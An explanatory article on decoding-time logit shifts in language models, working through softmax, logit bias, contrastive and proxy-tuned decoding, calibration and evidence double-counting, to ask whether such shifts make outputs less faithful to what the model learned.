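# Do changes made at decoding time make a language model's outputs less faithful to what it has learned?

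## How a model chooses its next token, and what can be changed at that point

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It learns these probabilities in training, when an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training text well. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. After that, the weights stay fixed. To produce text, separate software takes the model's scores and picks the words, a stage called decoding. This software can change the scores before it picks, and companies and researchers use this to enforce a file format, keep out toxic language, mark text as machine-written or raise accuracy. These changes raise the question of whether the words, the probabilities and the confidence expressed in the text are still good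 evidence of what the model learned.

### From scores to words

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, a model computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z(v))}{\sum_{u} \exp(z(u))}$$

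Here *z(v)* is the logit of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

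Suppose a model is asked which city is the capital of Australia, and only three answers matter, each a single token. The model gives Sydney a logit of 1.95, Canberra 0.69 and Melbourne 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor and the division cancels it. These probabilities are the model's unmodified distribution, the one it gives when nothing outside the model changes its logits.

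### Adding an outside score

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a conceptual paper on undisclosed steering of commercial assistants, writes the intervention in a general form. Some outside source gives each token a score *s(v)*, and a number λ, zero or greater, sets how strongly the score counts. The new logit is *z(v)* + λ*s(v)*. After softmax this comes to

$$P_{\text{served}}(v) \propto P(v)\,\exp(\lambda\, s(v))$$

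where the sign ∝ means that the results still need dividing by their total. Camargo calls the outcome the served distribution: the probabilities from which the software in fact draws the text. The amount added, λ*s(v)*, is the logit shift. It may depend on the text so far, and in Camargo's version on information about the user as well.

Adding 2 to Canberra's logit and leaving the others unchanged makes the exponentials 7, 14.78 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.31 for Sydney, 0.65 for Canberra and 0.04 for Melbourne. Canberra's odds relative to Sydney grow by a factor of *e*², or 7.39, as they would from any starting point. The change in a token's probability, however, depends on its initial value: the same +2 takes a token from 0.20 to 0.65, but one at 0.001 only to about 0.007. Melbourne loses more than half its probability even though its logit is unchanged, and its ratio to Sydney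 remains one to seven.

Under greedy decoding, by contrast, adding less than 1.25 to Canberra's logit leaves the output at Sydney, and adding more makes it Canberra every time. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an undated tutorial on a model from 2020, gives a real example of greedy decoding in which the model was asked for the capital of France. With a bias of −1 on the token " Paris", the answer was still " Paris", with a probability of about 0.20 against 0.18 for " par". With a bias of −10, the model gave the same answer in lower case, " paris", because the bias applied only to the capitalized token.

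The formula itself rules out almost nothing. Camargo proves that for any target distribution *Q* there is a score that produces it exactly, namely

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

provided *Q* gives no probability to a token that had none to begin with. Softmax never yields an exact zero, so in principle every distribution is within reach. To learn that a provider shifts logits is therefore to learn very little about its outputs. One has to know where *s* comes from and how large it is.

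Temperature, the most familiar decoding setting, brings in no outside information. The software divides every logit by a number *T* before softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly, and a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
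| 2 added to Canberra's logit | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No positive temperature puts Canberra ahead of Sydney. Temperature can be written in the general formula as a shift of (1/*T* − 1)*z(v)*, but this shift depends only on the model's own logits and can't reorder them. Top_p doesn't reorder the tokens it keeps either. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, presents it as an alternative to temperature. It keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability and discards the rest. At a share of 0.8, only Sydney and Canberra would remain, with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22.

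### Where outside scores come from

The simplest source is a fixed list. OpenAI's interface lets a programmer attach a bias between −100 and 100 to any token, where −100 in effect bans the token and 100 forces it. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a recipe site that wants microwave dishes. A bias of 1 on "microwave" often left the word out and 10 brought it in too often, so the example uses 5. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learned a list for an entire vocabulary from a model's own graded attempts at problems, and added it at every step. They show that the ideal correction generally depends on the prompt and the text so far, and that a single list can reproduce it exactly only if the correction favours the same tokens by the same margins in every context.

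Most other methods recompute the score at each step. In the expert and anti-expert design, two auxiliary models receive the same text as the main model, and the software adds the expert's logits to the main model's and subtracts the anti-expert's. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a small model with extra training as the expert and the same model before that training as the anti-expert. The difference that training made to the small model's logits is thus applied to a large model's.

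In contrastive decoding, the software only subtracts, taking some multiple of a weaker or worse-behaved model's logits away from the main model's. *CARE* (2025), a paper on safety, tried this with the logits of an "uncensored" variant of the main model running under a deliberately unsafe prompt. Both sets of logits can also come from a single model. To make a model rely more on a document, the software runs it with and without the document and adds a multiple of the difference. *Temporal Contrastive Decoding* (2026), a paper on audio models, describes a similar method for images, which compares the model's predictions for an image with its predictions for a distorted copy in order to suppress mentions of objects that aren't in the picture.

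For each candidate token, an attribute classifier estimates the probability that the text will have some property, such as politeness. If *s* is the logarithm of that estimate and λ is 1, the general formula becomes Bayes' rule: the probability of a token given politeness is proportional to its original probability times the probability of politeness given the token. Instead of using a trained classifier, An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, count how much more often each token occurs in texts of the wanted kind than in other texts. They then add a constant to the best-scoring tokens among those the model already rates as likely.

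A grammar mask, which keeps output within the rules of a programming language or data format, is also a logit shift. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes it as adding 0 to the logit of every permitted token and minus infinity to that of every forbidden one. Watermarks take *s* from a pseudorandom rule that marks part of the vocabulary as preferred at each step. Anyone who has the rule can later test whether a text contains more preferred tokens than expected by chance. Camargo cites SynthID-Text as a watermark built for large-scale use.

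These sources differ greatly in how much information they add. A watermark score contains no information about Australia, for example, while an expert model may have been trained on a good deal of text about it. If answers improve when an expert model is used, the improvement may have come from the expert rather than the original model.

### Where the change enters

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, sort interventions by whether they act on the input, the model's internals, or the output. A logit shift acts on the output. It is applied after the model has computed its logits and before softmax, so it doesn't affect the model's computation at that step. It can affect later steps only through the token that the software picks, which becomes part of their input. If the shift produces Canberra, the next step runs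 exactly as it would have if unmodified sampling had produced Canberra, which happens one time in five. Over a long text, the effect can build up. After several hundred shifted tokens, the model may be continuing a passage that it would almost never have written without the shifts.

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. In the common method, which An and colleagues describe, researchers compare the model's activity on opposed prompts, take the difference as a direction, and add that direction to the activity during the computation. This alters the logits, and getting the unaltered ones requires running the model again without the addition. Camargo's proof shows that a logit shift could match the resulting probabilities exactly, so the two kinds of system may be indistinguishable by their outputs. Given the same text, though, only steering changes the model's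 internal state.

Some evidence suggests that where a method intervenes matters in practice. Si and colleagues applied eight methods to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Internal methods improved truthfulness more but often reduced general usefulness, while output methods brought modest gains and usually did little harm. However, their output category covers more than logit shifts. It also includes methods that rewrite a finished draft.

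Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can shift its logits, and so can the company that serves it. Customers of hosted models are increasingly limited in what they can change. According to OpenAI's reference page, support for its settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In July 2025 Microsoft listed temperature, top_p, token probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for the reasoning models it hosted. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top_p. An and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues ran their experiments on downloadable models of one to nine billion parameters, and it is an open question how well such results apply to the largest hosted systems.

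### Faithful to what?

To call an output faithful is to compare it with something, and researchers have at least three things they could mean.

One is the unmodified distribution. The usual measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{served}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{served}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{served}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Adding 2 to Canberra's logit gives the served distribution a divergence of 0.47 nats from the unmodified one. The measure isn't symmetric, and exchanging the two distributions gives 0.42. The divergence over a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over texts drawn from the served distribution, so an intervention that averages 0.01 nats per token reaches 5 nats over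 500 tokens. KL divergence depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not their meaning, so a shift from " Paris" to " paris" raises it just as a shift to another city would.

Another standard is the conditioned distribution, which is the unmodified distribution over whole texts with every text that fails a stated requirement removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its target for code that has to obey a grammar. The remaining texts keep the proportions the model gave them, which a token-by-token mask doesn't generally guarantee. The requirement can also be about correctness. In their accuracy experiments, Cohen and colleagues scored each text so that the ideal target was the unmodified distribution restricted to texts with the correct final answer. Defining that target requires an answer key.

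The last standard is recoverable knowledge, which is anything that a reliable readout can show the model has learned, whether or not the model states it by default. A readout might be a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity. The readout must be reliable because a probe with enough capacity can learn an answer from its own training examples instead of finding it in the model.

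The same shift can be a distortion by one of these standards and an improvement by another, so a claim that an intervention distorts the output needs to name its standard. Suppose the question about Australia comes from a puzzle that accepts only answers of eight letters or more. This excludes Sydney, and the conditioned distribution gives Canberra 0.67 and Melbourne 0.33. Suppose also that a sound probe points to Canberra under every rewording of the question, although the model's default answer is Sydney. Adding 2 to Canberra's logit produces a distortion of 0.47 nats relative to the unmodified distribution. Relative to the conditioned distribution, the divergence is infinite, because the served distribution still gives 0.31 to Sydney, which the puzzle excludes. Judged by recoverable knowledge, the shift is an improvement, because the most likely answer now agrees with the probe.

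Accuracy is separate from faithfulness to what the model has learned. Canberra is the capital, so the shift makes the output more accurate. If the model had learned from bad sources and every probe pointed to Sydney, the same shift would have made the output just as accurate but moved it further from anything the model had learned.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its rate of success: of the answers to which it gives 70%, 70% are right. No single answer can show this. The common summary is expected calibration error. One sorts many answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

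$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.90 and it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80, so the gap is 0.10. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.60 and it gets 24 right, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives a calibration error of 0.06. A low error doesn't mean the model's confidence is informative. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time has an error of zero. The error also depends on how the answers are binned, and overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out.

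The confidence in such a calculation may be a probability that the software computes from the tokens, or a statement the model writes, such as "I am 90% sure". Even without an intervention, one token's probability can understate the probability of an answer, because the answer can be worded in several ways and the probabilities of all its wordings have to be added. In the GPT-3 example about France, " Paris" had a probability of 0.20 and " par", presumably the start of " paris", had 0.18. Another 0.03 went to " The", which could have begun a full sentence with the same answer.

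Stated confidence is text, and the software draws it token by token from the served distribution. A shift can therefore change it directly, as when a score for assertive style favours "certainly" over "probably". A shift can also change it indirectly by changing the answer. If the shift makes the text read Canberra, the model goes on to state its confidence in an answer it would otherwise have given one time in five. Decoding does not make the written "90%" match the token's probability of 0.65. Software can also record that probability either before the shift, when it is 0.20 for Canberra, or after it, when it is 0.65. A calibration error computed from one set of probabilities does not estimate the calibration error for the other.

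## The case that added logits make outputs less faithful

People who ask a language model a question usually take the answer as evidence of what the model learned. A logit shift puts content from another source into that answer, and nothing in the text shows which part came from where. Camargo contrasts this with a sponsored search result, which has its own place on the page. A shift in favour of a product changes what reads as the assistant's own judgment. The shift also adds no words to the model's input, so it can't leak into the output the way a hidden instruction sometimes does. Later text builds on the shifted output, so if a shift produces "Canberra", the next sentences may well give reasons for Canberra.

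The concern doesn't depend on bad motives or secrecy. It can be set out in steps:

1. Before any shift, the odds between two possible answers depend only on the model's weights and the text in its input.
2. A shift multiplies those odds by a factor that comes from outside the model.
3. The odds after the shift therefore depend partly on something the model did not learn.
4. People treat the served text, and any probabilities that come with it, as evidence of what the model learned.
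5. They will therefore credit the model with things it did not learn.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The claim about people is weaker, because a programmer who adds a grammar mask knows that the brackets in the output are partly due to the mask. The claim is more plausible for someone who reads a finished answer without knowing that the logits were shifted.

### The factor from outside

For two answers *a* and *b*, each a single token, the odds after a shift are

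$$\frac{P_{\text{served}}(a)}{P_{\text{served}}(b)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \times \exp\big(\lambda\,[s(a) - s(b)]\big)$$

Adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds, as evidence does in Bayesian reasoning. If an observation is four times as likely when *a* is true as when *b* is true, it multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by four. Adding 2 to Canberra's logit has the same effect as an observation that is 7.39 times as likely if Canberra is the capital as if it isn't, but a programmer can add the 2 without having observed anything.

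Raising the logit of the less likely of two answers reverses their ranking once the increase exceeds the gap between their logits. That gap is 1.39 for answers with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and 4.60 for answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Adding 2 to the less likely answer's logit lowers the 0.80 to 0.35, which reverses the ranking, but lowers the 0.99 only to 0.93. A shift of fixed size therefore mostly reverses rankings on questions where the model's learning was partial, and an accurate picture of its uncertainty matters most on those questions.

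### Small shifts over a long text

Over a whole text *y* of *n* tokens, the changes add up in the exponent:

$$\frac{P_{\text{served}}(y)}{P(y)} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[\lambda s_t(y_t) - \log Z_t\big]\right)$$

Here *Z*ₜ is the total by which the software divides at step *t* to make the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the bracketed quantity averages 0.1 nats more per token for one 100-token text than for another. At a single step, this difference would only move a token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.52. Over the whole text, it multiplies the first text's probability relative to the second by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the first text were a thousand times less likely than the second under the model's original distribution, it would be about 22 times more likely under the served distribution.

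This applies to texts, but not always to what they assert. A watermark favours some wordings of every answer, so it can make one wording thousands of times more likely than another while leaving the relative probabilities of the answers roughly unchanged. The build-up distorts content when the score favours the same kind of content throughout, as a score for optimism or a particular brand would.

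Cohen and colleagues, who add one fixed list of biases at every step, prove a guarantee that gets weaker with length. The average reward rises by at least

$$\frac{V_0}{R}\left(1 - e^{-R/\tau}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}$$

where *V*₀ is the variance of the reward among the model's own answers to a question, *R* is the range of the reward, τ sets how strongly the target holds to the unmodified distribution, ε is the largest distance between the fixed list and the ideal correction, and *T* is the number of tokens. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first term can't exceed 0.25. An ε of 0.1 then uses up the guarantee at 50 tokens, and 0.1 is already a demanding figure, because ε measures distance over the entire vocabulary. Losing a guarantee is not the same as doing harm, however, and the learned lists did raise scores on mathematical and reasoning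 tests.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding an outside score to the model's logits can give the wrong probability even when the source of the score is competent and honest.

Suppose a model and an outside scorer both start from even odds on an answer, and both rely on the same document, which favours the answer 4 to 1. Each gives the answer a probability of 0.80, which is correct because there is only one document. Adding their log-odds multiplies 4 by 4, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The output distribution is now much more confident, even though the scorer added no new information. A probability of 0.94 would be correct if the two had relied on separate pieces of evidence that each favoured the answer 4 to 1 and were independent given which answer is true.

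Sources may also share only part of their evidence. Each source's 4 to 1 might combine a shared finding worth 2 to 1 with a private one worth another 2 to 1.

| Evidence in common | Right odds | Right probability | Adding log-odds gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| A finding worth 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| None | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Both sources give a probability of 0.80 in every row, so no formula that uses only those two probabilities can be right in all three. The correct answer also depends on where the probabilities came from. Two language models trained on overlapping web text probably share a lot of evidence, and the amount will vary by question.

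Engineers who track moving objects with several sensors have the same difficulty. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) splits each sensor's evidence into a part unique to that sensor and a part shared with the others, and proposes dividing the product of two estimates by a weighted average of them. When the estimates are identical, this rule returns the same estimate, so it would give 0.80 in every row of the table. That removes the overconfidence in the top row but makes the other two rows underconfident. *Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019) quotes an earlier definition, under which a conservative rule must never count shared information twice and must replace independent information with a cautious approximation. According to the paper, a rule can meet both conditions and still produce a distribution that isn't conservative compared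 with the ideal combination.

Multiplying two sources' odds also counts the starting odds twice, an error that has no effect when those odds are even. Suppose the answer starts at odds of 1 to 9, and two sources have independent evidence, each worth 4 to 1. The evidence from either source alone gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. Multiplying the two sources' odds gives 16 to 81, or 0.16, so a second piece of evidence in favour of the answer appears to make it less likely. Dividing out the starting odds once gives the correct result, 16 to 9, or 0.64.

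### When subtracting an anti-expert helps

Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, a survey of ways to combine probability distributions, give the general form of that correction. Their multiplicative pool multiplies the sources' distributions and divides by the shared starting distribution once for every source beyond the first. They show that it is the correct rule when the sources' observations are independent given the truth. A more general version allows any weights:

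$$q \propto q_0^{\,1 - \sum_k w_k} \prod_k q_k^{\,w_k}$$

where *q*₀ is the shared starting distribution, and *qₖ* and *wₖ* are each source's distribution and weight. Give the main model a weight of 1 and an expert a weight of α, and the exponent of *q*₀ comes to −α. This is the expert and anti-expert design, with the anti-expert in the place of *q*₀. For weights other than one, Koliander and colleagues show the rule to be correct in a special case, a linear model with Gaussian noise, which is a long way from a language model's next token.

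Subtracting an anti-expert therefore prevents double counting when the anti-expert represents what the main model and the expert have in common, and everything else the expert knows is new to the main model. Suppose all three learned from the document that favours an answer 4 to 1. The expert's factor of 4 and the anti-expert's factor of 4 cancel, so the main model's odds correctly remain at 4 to 1.

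Now suppose the expert met the document only in its extra training. The anti-expert, which never saw it, gives even odds, so subtracting its logits cancels nothing. If the main model already knew the document, the served odds are 16 to 1 and the document is again counted twice. In Liu and colleagues' design, the subtraction removes what the small model knew before its extra training, but the large model may well have learned some of the new material already, because it is larger and learned more from its own training.

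Contrastive decoding without an expert can err in the opposite direction, removing something the main model has learned because the weaker model has learned it too. If both models assign odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a correct answer, subtracting all of the weaker model's logits leaves even odds, and subtracting half of them leaves 2 to 1.

Methods that compare a model's logits with and without a document can count evidence twice by design. Suppose the document moves the model from even odds to 4 to 1. Adding the full difference in logits to the run that already includes the document multiplies the odds by 4 again, giving 16 to 1. A developer may want this to overcome a model's tendency to neglect documents, but the resulting probability is 0.94, while the model gives 0.5 without the document and 0.8 with it.

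### Averages and products

The best-known negative result on combining experts' probabilities applies to averaging them (the linear pool), not to shifting logits. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, describes the usual error as underconfidence, which can arise because disagreement between the forecasts spreads the average out. In the bottom row of the table, averaging two reports of 0.80 gives 0.80 when the right probability is 0.94.

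Adding λ*s(v)* to a token's logit multiplies its probability by exp(λ*s(v)*), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Dividing these factors by their total over the vocabulary turns them into a probability distribution. The served distribution is then the rescaled product of that distribution and the model's, which machine-learning researchers call a product of experts. In the three-answer example, adding 2 to Canberra's logit is the same as multiplying by an expert distribution that gives Canberra a probability of 0.79. A product can be much sharper than any of the distributions in it, so its typical risk is overconfidence, whereas the typical risk of averaging is underconfidence.

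The logarithmic opinion pool lies between the two. It raises each source's probability to a weight, with the weights summing to one, and multiplies the results. Two sources that agree on 0.80 then yield 0.80. Koliander and colleagues show that, under this pool, giving every source the same new evidence before pooling has the same effect as applying it once afterwards, so shared evidence is counted once. Under the multiplicative pool, the same holds for evidence given to only one source, so private evidence counts in full. None of the ten rules they compare has both properties. An ordinary shift keeps the model's weight at one and adds a weight for the outside source, so the weights sum to more than one. This suits private evidence but overcounts shared evidence.

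In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended the criticism of averages to a wider family of rules that includes a geometric pool. They call a rule coherent if, in at least one possible situation, each forecast is exactly right given its own information, the forecasts sometimes differ, and the combination is exactly right given all the forecasts. Rules in the family are not coherent when their weights are positive and sum to at most one. However, the proof applies to continuous quantities and to cumulative probabilities (the chance that a quantity is at most some value), so it doesn't cover the probabilities of individual tokens. For yes-or-no events, Gneiting and Ranjan report that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) had proved special cases with weights summing to one and conjectured the rest. Gneiting and Ranjan agreed with the conjecture but did not prove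 it.

These results don't cover an ordinary logit shift, because its weights sum to more than one, or the expert and anti-expert design, because one of its weights is negative. Gneiting and Ranjan also give an example in which weights above one are exactly right. An event depends on the sum of two independent factors, and each forecaster sees one of them. The correct rule converts each probability to a point on the normal curve, multiplies each point by a weight above one, adds the results and converts the sum back to a probability. If both factors have a variance of one and both forecasters say 0.80, the correct combined probability is 0.99, so even the 0.94 from adding log-odds is too low.

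In practice, one can fit the total weight to past results. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum summary of work by Satopää and colleagues, describes a method that averages forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the average by a fitted factor. The method had better accuracy scores than the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool, even though the real forecasts did not follow the distribution it assumed. In the table, factors of 1, 1.5 and 2 would give the right answers in the top, middle and bottom rows respectively. The theory therefore counts against adding logits at a strength that nobody has checked against outcomes, but not for or against adding logits in general.

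### How much the argument proves

The odds argument shows that a shift moves the output away from the unmodified distribution, unless it adds the same amount to every token, but not that it moves the output away from the conditioned distribution. Cohen and colleagues derive an ideal correction that scores each candidate token by how well the model's own continuations from it would satisfy a stated reward, on average. When the reward is a pass or fail requirement, this correction produces the conditioned distribution exactly. The requirement comes from outside the model, but the model's own predictions determine the factor by which the odds between any two tokens change.

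The argument also doesn't show a departure from recoverable knowledge. Its first step, that the unshifted odds depend only on the weights and the input, is true, but those odds may still express what the weights contain rather badly. The conclusion that a shift hides what the model learned also requires the premise that the default output expressed it better, which arithmetic about odds can't establish.

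To show that added logits also cause errors about the world, one must further assume that the outside source is mistaken or repeats what the model already knew. Koliander and colleagues include in their comparison a "dictatorship" rule, which adopts one source's distribution and ignores the rest. Refusing every shift is a rule of this kind, perfectly faithful to the model's unmodified distribution but ignoring what other sources know. Double counting what the model already knew distorts confidence but may not change the answer. When both sources favour the same answer, raising its probability from 0.80 to 0.94 keeps it the most likely, so greedy decoding outputs the same token. How much real shifts damage calibration has to be measured.

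Length also magnifies errors that the model had before its logits were shifted. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, use an earlier result to show that a model can fit real text closely at each token and still, in the worst case, be badly wrong about how unpredictable long texts are. Their remedy is itself a logit shift. It scores each token by the uncertainty of the text expected to follow, with a strength fitted to real text. They prove that at the best strength the shifted model fits real text at least as well as the original. This would hold for any score, because a strength of zero leaves the model unchanged. The score comes from the model's own predictions, and only the strength is set using outside data. The guarantee covers only the kind of text used to fit the strength, so a strength fitted to news summaries could make the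 same model worse at stories.

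## The case that learned knowledge survives and may be better expressed

A logit shift doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase what the model has learned. Removing the shift restores exactly the original output distribution. The default output may also poorly reflect what the weights encode, in which case a shift could bring the answer closer to the knowledge that can be recovered from them.

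Decoding-time changes leave the model's weights unchanged by definition. Only experiments can settle whether models hold knowledge they don't state, and whether a decoding-time shift brings out that knowledge or adds knowledge from another source.

### What retraining costs

Developers who want to change a model's behaviour usually train it further, which can make it less accurate on facts it has already learned. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They collected simple facts that a model gave correctly under every prompt they tried, and others that it never gave correctly. They trained the model on 8,000 of each, then tested it on well-known facts they had held out. In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% as the model learned the question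 format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused almost no loss. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect of unknown facts with open-domain instruction data.

The damage also depends on what the new facts are about. A model trained to place an invented, city-like name in Greece made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Training on facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even with a million facts.

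Retraining doesn't have to cause this much loss. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised KL divergence from the output distribution of an earlier copy of the model, the loss shrank to about 2 points and the model still learned the new facts. A logit shift therefore has a clear advantage over ordinary retraining on new facts, but only a small one over retraining with this penalty. Wrong answers after retraining also don't prove that the facts are gone, since a model may know facts that its default output doesn't show.

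Unchanged weights also don't guarantee that a model will still state the facts it has learned. *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that a form of activation steering meant to increase truthfulness cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA from 56.58% to 48.41%. Steering is not a logit shift, but it also leaves the weights unchanged.

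### Knowledge missing from the default answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure whether models encode more facts than they express. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question they collect plausible answers and pair every correct one with every incorrect one. Given some way of scoring answers, the model's knowledge on that question is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

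A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal activity gives a clearly higher average *K* across many facts than any score computed from its token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three token-probability scores: the probability of the answer's text, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was right. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

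The test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The candidates for each question were 1,000 answers sampled from the model, plus the reference answer if the model had not produced it. The probe ranked answers better than every other score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage over the best other score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

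One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight. If each company's name were a single token, adding 4.2 to Volvo's logit would have put it ahead of BMW, in agreement with what the probe found inside the model. However, someone could have made the same change, and obtained the same output, just because they preferred Volvo.

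For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits the gain from choosing among a model's own samples. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right, and picking the sample that the probe scored highest got 23.7%. Adding the reference answer wherever it was missing from the samples raised that to 32.0%.

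Some of the gap may have other causes. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the scores it was compared with involved no such training. Ranking a supplied correct answer first is also easier than recalling it. Each question was asked in only one wording, and another wording might have produced the answer without a probe.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives a cruder measure. On questions drawn from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B's most probable choice was right 17.2% of the time, but its five most probable choices included the right answer 57.9% of the time. Five guesses succeed more often than one, and a change at decoding time would still need some basis for picking the right answer among them.

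*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared, without probes, what 13 models could do with the same fact in different contexts, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as encoding a fact if it could usually supply the missing name or date when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions without the passage, two of them reversed so that the original subject became the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when answering directly they failed the stricter test on roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts.

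Among models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to state apparently hidden knowledge in the right context. The original passage may sometimes have helped a model guess, although the researchers screened out facts that looked easy to guess.

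Their result suggests how a logit shift could bring out knowledge that the source of the shift doesn't have. Suppose the shift only favours words that open a line of reasoning. Those words become part of the input at later steps, where they could make a fact easier for the unmodified model to recall. The shift would then have changed how the model answers, but the fact would still have come from the model's own weights.

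### Proxy-tuning

Liu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that decoding-time methods might preserve knowledge better than retraining. Their evidence came from proxy-tuning, their version of the expert and anti-expert method. At each step the logits are

$$z_{\text{large}} + (z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

and the same sum can also be grouped as

$$z_{\text{small, tuned}} + (z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

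The formula's terms can be grouped as a large model plus the effect of a small model's training, or as a small tuned model plus the benefit of a larger model's initial training. Both groupings give identical outputs, so we can't tell from the formula whether an answer comes from the large model or the small one.

In the main experiments, the large model was an untuned Llama 2 with 13 or 70 billion parameters, and the expert was Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat version. Liu and colleagues compared the result with Meta's chat versions of the large models, which are the directly tuned models in the table. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a popular misconception, such as who really caused 9/11, and GSM contains arithmetic word problems. For TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues trained separate models on the task. All figures are percentages.

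| | 7B expert alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, open-ended: truthful | – | 60.0 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended: informative | – | 93.6 | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended: both | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| GSM | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |

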